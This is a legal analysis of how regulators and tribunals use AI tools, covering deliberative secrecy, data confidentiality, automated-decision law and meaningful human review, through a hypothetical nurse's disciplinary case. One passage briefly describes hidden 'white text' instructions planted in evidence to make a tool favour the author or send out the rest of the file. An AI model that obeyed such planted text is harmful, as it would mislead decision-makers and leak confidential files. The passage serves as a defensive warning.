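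According to HR Insider, a person is arguably entitled to notice when a decision-maker relied on an algorithm or a language model. Deciding what the notice should contain is difficult. A line like the one in Kumar's file gives the applicant very little information and may encourage speculative challenges. Adé's letter was more useful because, although she could see for herself that the duties were wrong, the disclosure pointed to a likely cause.

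A department's general statements about its use of AI are no substitute for reasons in the individual case. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, said in a 2025 briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, that it did not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but also that it used generative AI to create summaries. If an officer reads such a summary before deciding an application, AI has supported the decision in any ordinary sense.

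A sensible rule would require disclosure when a tool could have affected what the decision-makers knew or the reasons they gave. It would not cover a spell-checker. The nurse should receive the summary or score itself, early enough to correct it, because a notice that a tool was used would not tell her what it produced. Disclosure would sometimes invite arguments over tools that made no difference, but the summary already exists and takes almost no effort to send. Draft reasons are harder to disclose because they may reveal what the panel members said to one another in private.

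## Why deliberations are kept out of AI tools

After the nurse's hearing, the three panel members talk in private. One of them says at first that she should be struck off, then changes his mind when a colleague reminds him of the pharmacist's email. The nurse will receive reasons for the final decision, but nobody will tell her about that conversation, and a court will very rarely make the members describe it.

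Much of the case law on this protection, deliberative secrecy, comes from Canada. In *Cherubini Metal Works Ltd. v. Nova Scotia (Attorney General)* (2007), the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal applied it to a licensing body. An inspector had ordered a metal company to use certified crane operators, and a provincial board of examiners refused certificates to the company's long-serving employees. The plant later closed, and the company sued the province for harassing it out of business. The court refused to let the company question two former board members under oath.

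Judges usually justify the secrecy on three grounds. Members speak more candidly if nobody will quote them later. They are more independent if they never have to defend what they said to the regulator that appointed them or to the losing party. Cases stay closed because a nurse who loses can't reopen hers by cross-examining the panel. The Nova Scotia judges added that members might otherwise spend more time testifying about decisions than making them. Judges say less about the privacy of the people in the file, but it matters in practice because a frank discussion may cover the patient's injuries, the nurse's health and whether a ward manager lied.

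How candidly members speak depends on what they expect to happen to their words. If they think a tool is storing the discussion, they may keep tentative doubts to themselves, even if no one ever reads the log.

The protection does not cover everything a public body does. In *Commission scolaire de Laval et al. v. Syndicat de l'enseignement* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada held that it did not apply to a school board acting as an employer. Daly argues in *The Prospects for Candour in Canada* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023) that it still applies wherever its purposes require it, but less strongly, if at all, to discretionary powers such as a minister's. A disciplinary panel is plainly covered, but an official who decides alone to refuse a licence has a weaker claim because there is no debate among colleagues to protect.

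### Consulting colleagues and consulting a tool

The people who hear a case must decide it, but they may discuss it with colleagues who did not. The Supreme Court of Canada set conditions for this in *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), which it later summarised as follows:

- The members deciding the case must ask for the consultation themselves, and nobody above them may impose it.
- The discussion must keep to law and policy, and take the facts from the members who heard the evidence.
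- Those members must remain free to decide as they think right.

*Tremblay* (1992) concerned a Quebec commission whose draft decisions went to its legal counsel for approval and to meetings of the full membership. The Supreme Court lifted the secrecy over that process. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal later explained that secrecy remains the rule for tribunals, but that they can't rely on it as fully as courts can. Someone challenging a tribunal's decision can have the secrecy lifted by showing "valid reasons for believing" that the process was unfair.

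The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ellis-Don Ltd. v. Labour Relations Board (Ont.) et al* (2001) shows how hard it can be to prove that a tribunal deliberated improperly. A union complained that a building contractor had hired a non-union electrical firm. The labour board's panel drafted a decision that the union had abandoned its rights, asked for a meeting of the full board, and then decided the opposite. The contractor suspected that the meeting had changed the panel's view of the facts. The Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that panels may change their minds and that, without other evidence, a court presumes the process was regular.

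None of these cases involved software, but the conditions adapt to it quite well. Suppose the nurse's regulator buys a tool that compares draft decisions with past ones and suggests a consistent sanction. A panel that chooses to consult it about the usual range of sanctions is doing roughly what the Ontario panel did. If managers make every panel run its draft through the tool, they are imposing the consultation. If the tool also rates how believable the nurse was, evidence is being reassessed outside the panel that heard it. The comparison fails on confidentiality, because colleagues at a full board meeting are bound by the same secrecy as the panel, whereas a software company is bound only by what it has agreed to.

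### Three duties that protect different things

Three separate duties may apply to text that policies often group together as "confidential information". Deliberative secrecy protects how and why a panel decided. Statutory secrecy comes from the legislation that sets up a regulator. Such legislation often forbids staff and committee members to pass on what they learn at work except for listed purposes, as Ontario's Regulated Health Professions Act does. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, whoever holds it and whether or not it is secret.

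The duties often overlap, but not always:

| Text in the nurse's case | Deliberative secrecy | Statutory secrecy | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel member's note that the ward manager seemed to be lying | Yes | Often | Yes |
| A member's note that warnings are too weak for dosing errors, with no names or facts | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| The pharmacist's email during the investigation | No | Often | Yes |
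| The panel's published decision naming the nurse | No | No | Yes |

The usual advice to staff who want to use a chatbot is to delete names. This helps with data protection but does not keep deliberations secret, because a note can reveal a member's thinking without identifying anyone.

A manager who approves an AI tool can't add to the exceptions listed in a statute that restricts disclosure. Before investigators put the pharmacist's email into a vendor's system, someone has to check whether the statute lets a contractor receive it. Data protection law is more flexible. A UK regulator can generally have a company process personal data on its behalf if the contract limits the company to the regulator's instructions and the arrangement meets the law's other requirements, which are stricter for health information.

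Even when no secrecy clause applies, a court may protect an investigation file under public interest privilege, which lets a judge withhold evidence when secrecy matters more than disclosure. Administrative Law Matters gives the example of *Slansky* (2013), in which the Federal Court of Appeal protected a report written for the Canadian Judicial Council about allegations against a judge. The information in the report came from people who had been promised confidentiality.

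Data protection can also conflict with deliberative secrecy, because it often gives people a right to see information about themselves. In *Canada v. Canada (Labour Relations Board)* (1996), the Federal Court of Canada held that notes board members took during a hearing were exempt from that right. The court accepted that disclosure would probably do harm by taking away a tool the members needed for their work. It reasoned that a judge must be able to take notes without fearing that someone will later use them for another purpose.

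### What happens to text after someone presses enter

If the panel chair pastes the members' notes into a public chatbot to tidy them up, her device encrypts the text and sends it to the provider, often in another country. Encryption protects the notes on the way, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt them to reply.

The service then usually saves the conversation in her account, and the provider may keep further logs to check for faults or misuse. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), guidance from OVIC, the information commissioner's office in Victoria, Australia, warns that a provider may keep such text indefinitely and that a public body may be unable to get it back. Some services promise to erase deleted chats after a set time, but a court can override that promise. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats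 during a copyright case.

Some providers also use customers' conversations to train later models. Models do not normally learn from conversations as they happen, so the chair's notes would not appear in a stranger's chat the next morning. Later training would combine the notes with a very large amount of other text. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that occurred many times. A model is unlikely to reproduce a single set of notes word for word, but nobody can guarantee that it won't.

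People at the provider may also read the text. OVIC gives the hypothetical example of a hiring manager who enters five candidates' CVs, interview notes and references and asks for a report recommending one of them. Trainers at the overseas company then review the material to improve the model. In OVIC's view, the manager has unlawfully disclosed all five people's information, even though the report covered only one of them. Switching off chat history and opting out of training reduce later uses of the information but don't undo the original disclosure.

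The tool's reply is also a new record. OVIC treats any personal information that a tool generates as newly collected. In its example, a teacher asks a tool for an email to a pupil's parents, dislikes the tone and tries again, and the second version contains a different opinion of the child. If the panel chair asks for three versions of a paragraph about the nurse's honesty, the regulator may end up with three recorded opinions of her, two of which no member ever held. It may then have to keep them, secure them and decide whether she is entitled to see them.

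### Does uploading make something public?

The strongest judicial statement on this point is the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a joint ruling on two immigration matters usually cited as *UK and Munir*. The judges had called in an immigration adviser, Tahir Mohammed, to explain why his grounds of appeal cited a non-existent case. He told them he had also used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise Home Office decision letters. The judges said that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". In their view, this breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the protection for communications between lawyers and clients. They thought "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

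The judges' distinction misdescribes the technology in two ways. First, an open-source model is one that anybody may download and run, whereas ChatGPT is a service that runs on a company's own computers. Second, a regulator that runs a downloaded model on an isolated machine sends nothing to anyone. Read literally, the distinction would forbid the most private arrangement available and allow some much riskier ones. Brand names aren't a reliable guide to privacy either, since Microsoft and OpenAI both offer consumer and business versions of their products on different terms.

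The provider can access text typed into ChatGPT, but the public can't look it up unless the user shares the conversation through a public link or something goes wrong.

Despite these mistakes, the judges' conclusion on confidentiality holds, because giving a secret to even one unauthorised company is a breach. Their conclusion on privilege is less secure. English courts accept that someone can share a privileged document in confidence with one outsider without losing privilege against everybody else. This exception is unlikely to apply if the provider reserves the right to reuse the text, but more likely to apply if it has promised to keep the text confidential. The judges also did not need the remark to decide the case, which concerned false citations.

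The rules of privilege carry over badly to deliberations. Privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up, but deliberative secrecy does not belong to any one panel member, as an Ontario court held in *Grogan v Ontario College of Teachers* (2023). If the panel chair pastes her deliberation notes into a chatbot, she has broken her duty and the notes are no longer secret from the provider, but the nurse whose case the panel is deciding would probably still have no right to demand them.

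The guidance for judges in England and Wales contains a similar warning. The current version was published on 31 October 2025 and refined earlier advice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), senior judges tell colleagues and their staff not to enter anything into a public chatbot that is not already public, and to treat whatever they enter as "published to all the world". They should also use work devices, refuse a phone app's requests for access to other information, and report accidental disclosures of personal data as data incidents.

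The guidance also overstates a technical point when it says that public chatbots remember everything users type and can use it to answer other people. A few lines later, it says that disabling the chat history should keep judges' data out of training and lead to its deletion after 30 days, but that judges should assume disclosure anyway. The instruction to assume disclosure is sound, because judges have no practical way to check what a provider does with the text and can avoid the risk simply by not pasting it in.

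The judges' guidance does not bind professional regulators' panels, but Farquhar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in regulatory tribunals*, recommends that they adapt it. Its rule on confidential information covers public chatbots, and the announcement that accompanied it, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), also reminds judges to keep private information out of public AI tools. Kingsley Napley's *Hidden AI* (2026) omits the word "public" and describes the guidance as keeping confidential information out of "AI tools". A regulator that made the same omission would adopt a much stricter rule than the judges' rule.

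Some lawyers would welcome the stricter rule. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, argues that decision-makers who use AI lose deliberative secrecy because the tool passes what they enter to other users. That is a fair worry about consumer services that train on conversations, but it does not apply to a model on the regulator's own computers or to a vendor that keeps a promise not to train on the text.

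### What approval changes

An approved tool may run on a vendor's servers or on the regulator's own computers. The difference matters for some risks and not for others:

| Risk | Public tool | Approved tool on a vendor's servers | Approved tool on the regulator's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company receives the text | Yes | Yes, under contract | No |
| Someone trains a model on it | Possible | The contract can forbid it | Only if the regulator does so |
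| The provider's staff read it | Possible | The contract can restrict it | No, unless they get access for support |
| Colleagues at the regulator read it | Less likely | Possible | Possible |
| Stored text becomes evidence in a dispute | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The tool influences the panel | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A contract can't guarantee confidentiality, because the vendor or one of its subcontractors can break its terms or be hacked. Running the tool in-house avoids the risk from vendors, but a small regulator may be worse at security than a large software company.

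The risk that colleagues will see a panel's deliberations deserves more attention than it usually gets. A professional regulator often investigates a nurse, presents the case against her and provides the panel that decides it. If the panel's prompts sit on a shared system, the regulator's lawyers might learn that one member doubts their main witness while they can still call another. A stranger overseas who saw the same prompt would probably do the nurse no harm. Some office assistants also search every document a user has permission to open, so if permissions are set wrongly, an investigator's question could bring up the panel's notes even if the investigator wasn't looking for them. Approving an AI tool protects deliberations only if panels have a separate space that investigators, lawyers and managers can't open.

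Approving a tool also doesn't protect it from instructions hidden in the evidence. The judicial guidance warns of "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. Someone could use it to tell the tool to describe the document's author favourably. If the tool can send emails or visit websites, they could also try to make it pass on the rest of the file.

The Scottish complaints office mentioned earlier therefore has a reason to keep internal deliberations out of even its approved tools. Vetting can deal with most of what happens outside an organisation, but it doesn't stop a new record of private thinking from appearing inside. But the rule also denies staff help with tasks like checking a draft for unanswered arguments. A regulator with properly separated storage could reasonably allow that use.

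### The note-taker in the room

AI note-takers transcribe online meetings and send round a summary, and they can join without anyone deciding to use them. In an Ontario case, a physician who had left a hospital was still invited to a recurring online meeting at his personal email address. According to DWW's *An Otter Disaster*, he had used the same address to open an account with Otter.ai, a transcription service, and had given it access to his calendar. The tool joined the meeting without him. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* records that it captured the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients and emailed the transcript to the participants, which was how the hospital found out.

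The hospital told everyone to delete the transcript, directed the former physician to ask Otter.ai to do the same, notified the patients or their estates, and set up firewalls to block such tools. The same thing could happen to a disciplinary panel if a former member stayed on the invitation to its deliberations, and people who had read the transcript would still know who had argued for what after it was deleted.

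OVIC (2025) prohibits visitors from using public generative AI tools in any meeting with its staff. It also asks them not to use any generative AI in meetings about sensitive information, including for recording or drafting minutes. For other meetings, staff decide case by case whether to accept a tool that keeps its data within the visitor's organisation. Visitors should announce the tool at the start and explain its purpose and what will happen to the output. If a visitor uses one in a sensitive meeting, OVIC staff may speak only in general terms and give details later. Staff may also ask to check any minutes that an AI tool produces.

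For sensitive meetings this is partly a request, and OVIC wrote it for visitors, not for its own private deliberations. A panel needs a firmer rule. An accurate transcript may be worse for a panel than a poor one, because it records the member's first view that the nurse should be struck off, along with his name and the time. The author of handwritten notes, by contrast, chooses what to include. The judicial guidance lists transcribing and summarising meetings as administrative tasks AI can do, which is sensible for routine meetings but a poor idea for a panel's deliberations.

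### May a court ask whether the panel used AI?

Suppose the nurse suspects that an AI tool wrote the panel's reasons. She can't question the members without evidence that something went wrong, and most of that evidence is in the deliberations she isn't allowed to see.

*Grogan* is the closest case so far, although it involved no AI. The Ontario College of Teachers had revoked a teacher's licence. Years later, a panel member who had resigned before the hearing ended swore that she believed College staff had told the panel to find the teacher guilty and had written its decision. The teacher asked for the member's notes, which were in the College's files. LeBlanc's *Deliberative secrecy for tribunals reinforced* (2023) reports that the court decided it had no power to order their release and would have refused anyway, because the allegation was "conjecture". McCarthy Tétrault, which acted for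 the College, describes the test in *The Divisional Court Reiterates the Importance of Deliberative Secrecy* (2023) as requiring a clearly articulated and objectively reasonable concern that someone may have infringed a legal right.

If the claim were about a chatbot instead of College staff, a nurse who argued only that the reasons sound machine-written would lose, and rightly, since people also write stock phrases. Internal documents may not help her much either. Mondaq's *Recent interpretation on the scope of a tribunal's solicitor client privilege* reports that an Ontario ruling upheld a tribunal's claim of deliberative privilege over documents, including an internal memo, about how its members consulted one another.

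In *ARIHQ*, the Quebec arbitrator's case, Justice Sheehan avoided the problem of deliberative secrecy because anyone could check the invented authorities in the award. Daly, commenting on the case in Administrative Law Matters, goes further. He suggests that invented citations or other signs of AI use on the face of a decision may justify lifting the secrecy and requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used AI, "including the prompts". The aim would be to find out whether the decision-maker had really made the decision.

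Invented citations seem to meet the *Grogan* test, because anyone can check them and they give an objective reason for concern. Daly's remedy is harder to reconcile with older law. *Cherubini* distinguishes how a tribunal decides from why. A court may lift the secrecy over the process for good reason, but the Nova Scotia judges left open whether it can ever lift the secrecy over members' thinking. They also held that a court should lift no more secrecy than necessary and should consider whether the information is available elsewhere.

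Prompts can reveal both a panel's process and its members' thinking. Whether panels normally get an AI summary is a question about process. A prompt that reads "explain why we reject her account of the boxes, though one of us has doubts" is about as close to a member's thinking as a document can be. A court could therefore first ask whether the panel used a tool, which one and for what task. If the answers left a real doubt about who had decided, a judge could read the prompts privately and release only what bore on that doubt.

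It may also matter whom the court asks. In *Payne v Ontario Human Rights Commission* (2000), which the judge in *Grogan* distinguished, the court allowed a staff member who had been present during the deliberations to be asked what material she had given the decision-makers. The employee who runs the regulator's AI system could answer much the same question about a summary or a draft, and no panel member would have to testify.

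Daly's trigger depends on invented authorities, so it catches people who use an unreliable tool without checking it. If a panel hands its whole decision to a better model that cites genuine authorities, the nurse can point to nothing in the written decision, even though the panel has given away more of its power than the arbitrator may have. As invented authorities become rarer, the trigger will probably catch fewer of the most serious cases.

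She also can't count on the panel to volunteer the information. Under the judicial guidance, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and Farquhar applies the same approach to regulators' panels. That is reasonable for a search that found a familiar case, but much less reasonable when a tool wrote the first draft of the reasons.

Daly proposes that tribunals either give decision-makers computers without access to generative AI or use internal systems that mark AI-generated text. The second option would leave evidence of AI use without recording the debate. A regulator could similarly keep a short log, separate from the panel's notes, of which tool the members used, when, and for what task. The log would keep the members' disagreements private. But if it showed that the tool had produced complete reasons for suspending the nurse an hour before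 the members first met to discuss her case, she would have the valid reason that *Tremblay* requires.

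## When human approval makes a decision human

Suppose the log shows that a tool wrote the panel's reasons before the members met, and that all three then signed them. The regulator would cite the signatures as evidence that the members made the decision. How strong that evidence is depends on what the members did before signing and on what a signature is supposed to add.

### What approval is for

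People want three things from human approval. The first is legal authority, since a suspension is valid only if the panel named in law decided on it. The second is correction by someone who knows the case, reads the tool's output and fixes its errors. The third is a person who answers for the result to a court, Parliament or the nurse.

A signature can supply legal authority or accountability without correcting errors. The panel might hear the witnesses, read the file, argue for an afternoon and suspend the nurse, partly because the tool's summary of hospital policy wrongly states that two nurses must check every dose. The members used their own judgment, so they had the authority the law requires, but they did not correct the error. Software could also renew 5,000 licences overnight and sign each letter with the registrar's name, making the registrar accountable for all the renewals even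 though he or she had corrected none of them.

When a rule requires only that a person approve the output, everyone can assume that the approval supplies all three. The dock labour cases show that courts will examine who actually used the power, not just who signed the decision. Data protection law uses a separate test to determine whether someone gets special protection against automated decisions.

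### When a score is already the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A professional regulator would almost certainly need legal authorisation, because a nurse, for example, has no contract with her regulator, and her consent means little if she cannot work without giving it.

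Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape it by fabricating human involvement, such as by having an employee merely click "confirm". The reviewer, they said, needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her the number and a general description of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan.

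The Court disagreed, holding that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The judges also saw that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could then decline to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because it did not know how the agency had reached it.

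The nurse's score of 82 could therefore be a decision even though a case examiner signs the referral to a panel. That depends largely on what "draws strongly" means, and a high rate of agreement does not settle the question. If case examiners refer 97 of every 100 nurses who score above 80, they might be copying the score, or they might be reading every file and agreeing with a good tool. A court could look at the three they did not refer, how long they spent on each case, and whether their reasons include anything the score did not reflect.

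*SCHUFA* applies less clearly to a regulator's own tool than to a vendor's. A regulator that calculates the score itself also makes the decision, so it can't send the nurse to someone else for an explanation. But it would be strange if she lost protection because her regulator ran the software itself. A court would probably reach a similar result by asking whether the case examiner's involvement was real.

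Cases are easier to judge when no human was involved at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and sometimes permanently for low customer ratings, and drivers could not earn on the app while they were locked out. A French human rights group had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Losing a profession is at least as serious as losing access to an app, so a regulator that suspended nurses without human involvement would struggle to argue that the effect was insignificant.

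### Britain reverses the default

UK law used to contain the same prohibition, which stopped an organisation from making a significant decision by automated means alone unless an exception allowed it. Articles 22A to 22D have now replaced it in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and Huq dates the new safeguards from 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make such a decision unless an exception forbids it, but it must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and give them a way to contest the result.

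The main exception concerns sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

This exception probably applies to much of professional regulation. The NMC must be satisfied about every applicant's health, and a complaint about a dosing error contains a patient's medical details. The wording refers to any processing of health data, not only data about the person being judged, so the nurse could argue that it covers her case. Criminal convictions are not on the list of sensitive categories, so software could refuse an applicant over a conviction without breaching this restriction. The regulator would still need legislation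 that lets software decide.

Adding a person to a decision used to let an organisation escape a prohibition, but since the reversal it lets the organisation escape the safeguards. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that this gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does little more than sign off. They also point out that the UK right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" now applies only to decisions that trigger those safeguards. If software alone suspends the nurse, she can demand an explanation and a human review, but she loses both rights under data protection law if an employee glances at the same output and approves it, and that is accepted as meaningful involvement. She would still have her ordinary right to a fair procedure.

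Article 22D lets ministers decide, by regulations that Parliament must approve, whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

A more detailed test appears in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK. The ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May. Under the draft, the person involved should:

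- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved.

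Under the timing requirement, designing the system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because the designers finish before anyone's case exists. An appeal to a person afterwards does not count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO treats that as lacking meaningful human involvement. A regulator would be doing much the same thing if its software refused licences and its registrar heard objections, even if the registrar was fair.

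Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. Regulators have more legal training than most recruiters, but they could easily make the same mistake, because a recommendation can gradually become a decision as staff get busier and stop opening the files.

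### Canada attaches the rules to the tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. The examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include scores, recommendations, summaries of a client's information and triage by machine-defined criteria, even where an officer makes the final decision. The decisions covered include opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The Directive does not cover a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, as regulations require.

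The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It would cover both the nurse's risk score and her four-page summary if her regulator were a federal department, but neither her regulator nor the provincial colleges that license nurses in Canada are federal departments.

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department assesses a system before using it, and the resulting percentage score places the system at one of four impact levels. The effects of decisions tend to range from slight, brief and reversible at level I to very serious and permanent at level IV. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at defined points in the process and a human must make the final decision. Before it operates, a level III system needs permission from the department's most senior official,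 and a level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Striking off a nurse would probably belong at level III or above, because the effects are serious, lasting and hard to reverse. But the official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment and may prefer a lower level because it brings fewer duties. The department must publish the results, so outsiders can at least object.

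The Canadian government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025 to make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its proposal from the previous November, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a final human decision at the two higher levels and described in more detail what that involves. People would review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. Departments would record overrides and use them to find faults. This is an improvement because an official can make a final decision with just a click, but others can see when an official has failed to check the output for accuracy.

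### Montana and the EU's AI Act

Some American states have also begun to require human review. Montana's House Bill 178, which became law in 2025, limits how state and local government may use AI and requires a person in an appropriately responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations. This requirement addresses the reviewer's position more than the quality of the review, so it does more to establish authority and accountability than to correct errors.

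In *State v Loomis* (2016), which Sargeant and colleagues discuss, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score when sentencing, provided that it was not the sole basis for the sentence and came with five written warnings about the tool's limits. The warnings were unlikely to make judges sceptical, since judges have little ability to evaluate such a tool and would already have seen the score.

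The EU's AI Act sets detailed oversight rules for systems on its high-risk list, but the list does not name professional licensing. One heading covers employment and "access to self-employment", which could include licensing a midwife or lawyer who works alone, but the items under it deal with recruiting people and managing them at work. Another entry covers tools that help a judicial authority research the facts and apply the law, so it would probably cover professional discipline in countries where a special court handles it. An ordinary licensing committee seems to fall outside both, and if so, the nurse could not use the Act's right to an explanation either.

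Where the high-risk rules apply, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. The organisation must choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

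The main difference between these laws is in what an organisation gains by involving a person:

| Law | What it covers | Effect of real human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Significant decisions that are solely automated | The prohibition no longer applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions that are solely automated | The special safeguards no longer apply |
| Canada's Directive | Federal systems that make or assist administrative decisions | Meets one duty at levels III and IV, while the others remain |
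| Montana, House Bill 178 | Certain government decisions and recommendations by AI | Meets the duty to have a human review |

Canada's design seems the best of these for someone in the nurse's position. A department there must still give people notice and an explanation after a human has signed the decision, so it has less to gain from a token reviewer.

### What a reviewer needs

Together, these tests suggest five conditions for real human involvement: power to depart from the machine's output, competence, time, access to the underlying file, and a record.

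Reviewers must be able to override a system in practice as well as under the rules. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for doing so. Even a little extra work can act as a penalty. If agreeing with the tool takes one click, but disagreeing takes a written explanation and a manager's consent, a tired case officer will tend to agree. Sargeant and colleagues propose that reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree. They think this is probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, but add that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

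Competence requires understanding the profession as well as the tool. Someone who understands risk scores but has never worked on a ward may not see why two nearly identical boxes matter.

The ICO's list does not include time, but it implies the need for it, because a reviewer cannot take a file into account without time to read it. At one minute a page, the nurse's 600 pages take ten hours. If the regulator's timetable gives a case examiner 30 minutes, the regulator has in effect decided that the examiner will rely on the summary. Similarly, a link to the evidence is useful only if the reviewer follows it, at least for the points that could change the result.

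A useful record contains what the tool produced, which documents the reviewer opened, and what they changed or why they agreed. Without one, a regulator will struggle to show that its reviewers did anything, though a record can't prove that they thought hard. A reviewer who lacks any of the five conditions is badly placed to correct the tool, and even one who meets them all may still miss a lot, as experiments on automation bias have found.

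### Two hundred renewals in an hour

An officer who approves 200 licence renewals in an hour spends 18 seconds on each. If the software only checks that each nurse has paid the fee, recorded the required hours and declared no convictions or health problems, the officer's review adds almost nothing. That may be acceptable, because people settled the criteria in advance and left very little to decide. The ICO's draft would probably not treat this as a decision by the system, since it gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and leaves a program to apply the rule.

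Now suppose the software also judges whether each nurse's written account of her recent learning seems genuine, and recommends renewal for all 200. It has evaluated people, and no officer can read and assess such an account in 18 seconds, so the decisions are automated even though an officer signs them. Under the 2019 advice, a nominally human decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

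The officer could use the same hour better if fixed rules cleared 190 nurses and picked out the ten who had declared something. The officer could then release the 190 as a batch and spend five or six minutes on each of the others, or longer on a difficult case. This split is safe only if the rules leave no judgment to the software, because a model that chose the ten would also be deciding that nobody needs to look at the 190.

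Data protection law doesn't help much with mistaken renewals. The ICO counts approving a licence as a significant decision, just like refusing one, but the safeguards belong to the nurse, who is unlikely to contest her own renewal. If software renews an unsafe nurse, her patients are at risk but have no equivalent right to contest the decision.

### A panel that reads only the summary

Suppose a panel decides the nurse's case on paper. Its members have the power to decide, know the profession, set aside an afternoon and keep careful notes. They could open the file, but they read only the tool's four pages, which leave out the pharmacist's email.

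This might count as human involvement under data protection law, because the members discussed the case and reached a conclusion that no tool had proposed. A summary that recommends nothing is also harder to call a decision than a credit score, so the nurse can rely on *SCHUFA* only to a limited extent. She could reply that the summary determined the result by omitting her best evidence, and that the members did not take into account the data behind the decision. Her argument seems stronger under the ICO's draft, but a court could easily disagree.

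She has a stronger claim under administrative fairness, because the members, like the Australian minister who relied on a summary, judged material they had not read. A panel's decision can therefore be unfair and unlawful even if it legally counts as human. A regulator that checks only whether it has avoided "automated decision-making" could miss that unfairness.

The panel can fix the problem without reading everything, but its record should show that it read the nurse's submissions and opened the evidence behind each disputed point.

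### A tool that closes complaints

Suppose the regulator receives 1,000 complaints each month. The tool closes the 400 with the lowest scores, and staff read the other 600 carefully. The regulator could truthfully say that a person reviews every case it investigates, even though nobody has looked at 40% of the complaints.

Careful work on the 600 does not make the other closures human decisions. A monthly check of 40 closed complaints would not do so either, because nobody would have read the remaining 360. Checking a sample does help the regulator estimate how often the tool is wrong, but 40 is a small sample. If four of the 400 complaints were serious, the check would miss all four about two times in three.

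The regulator may say that its tool only sorts complaints. *When is a decision automated* recounts that the UK Home Office defended its old visa-streaming tool this way, claiming that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That defence is reasonable if a person decides every case in every queue, but it can fail even for a tool that only ranks complaints. If staff can read 600 a month and always start with the highest scores, the complaints at the bottom may wait forever, and the effect on the patients who made them is much the same as if someone had closed them.

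Data protection law again fits poorly, because closing a complaint helps the nurse, and the complainant would have to show that the closure significantly affected her. A patient who suffered serious harm could fairly argue this, but someone who objected to a nurse's tone probably could not. The rule against sub-delegation works better here because it depends on who had the power to close the complaint, not on how badly anyone suffered.

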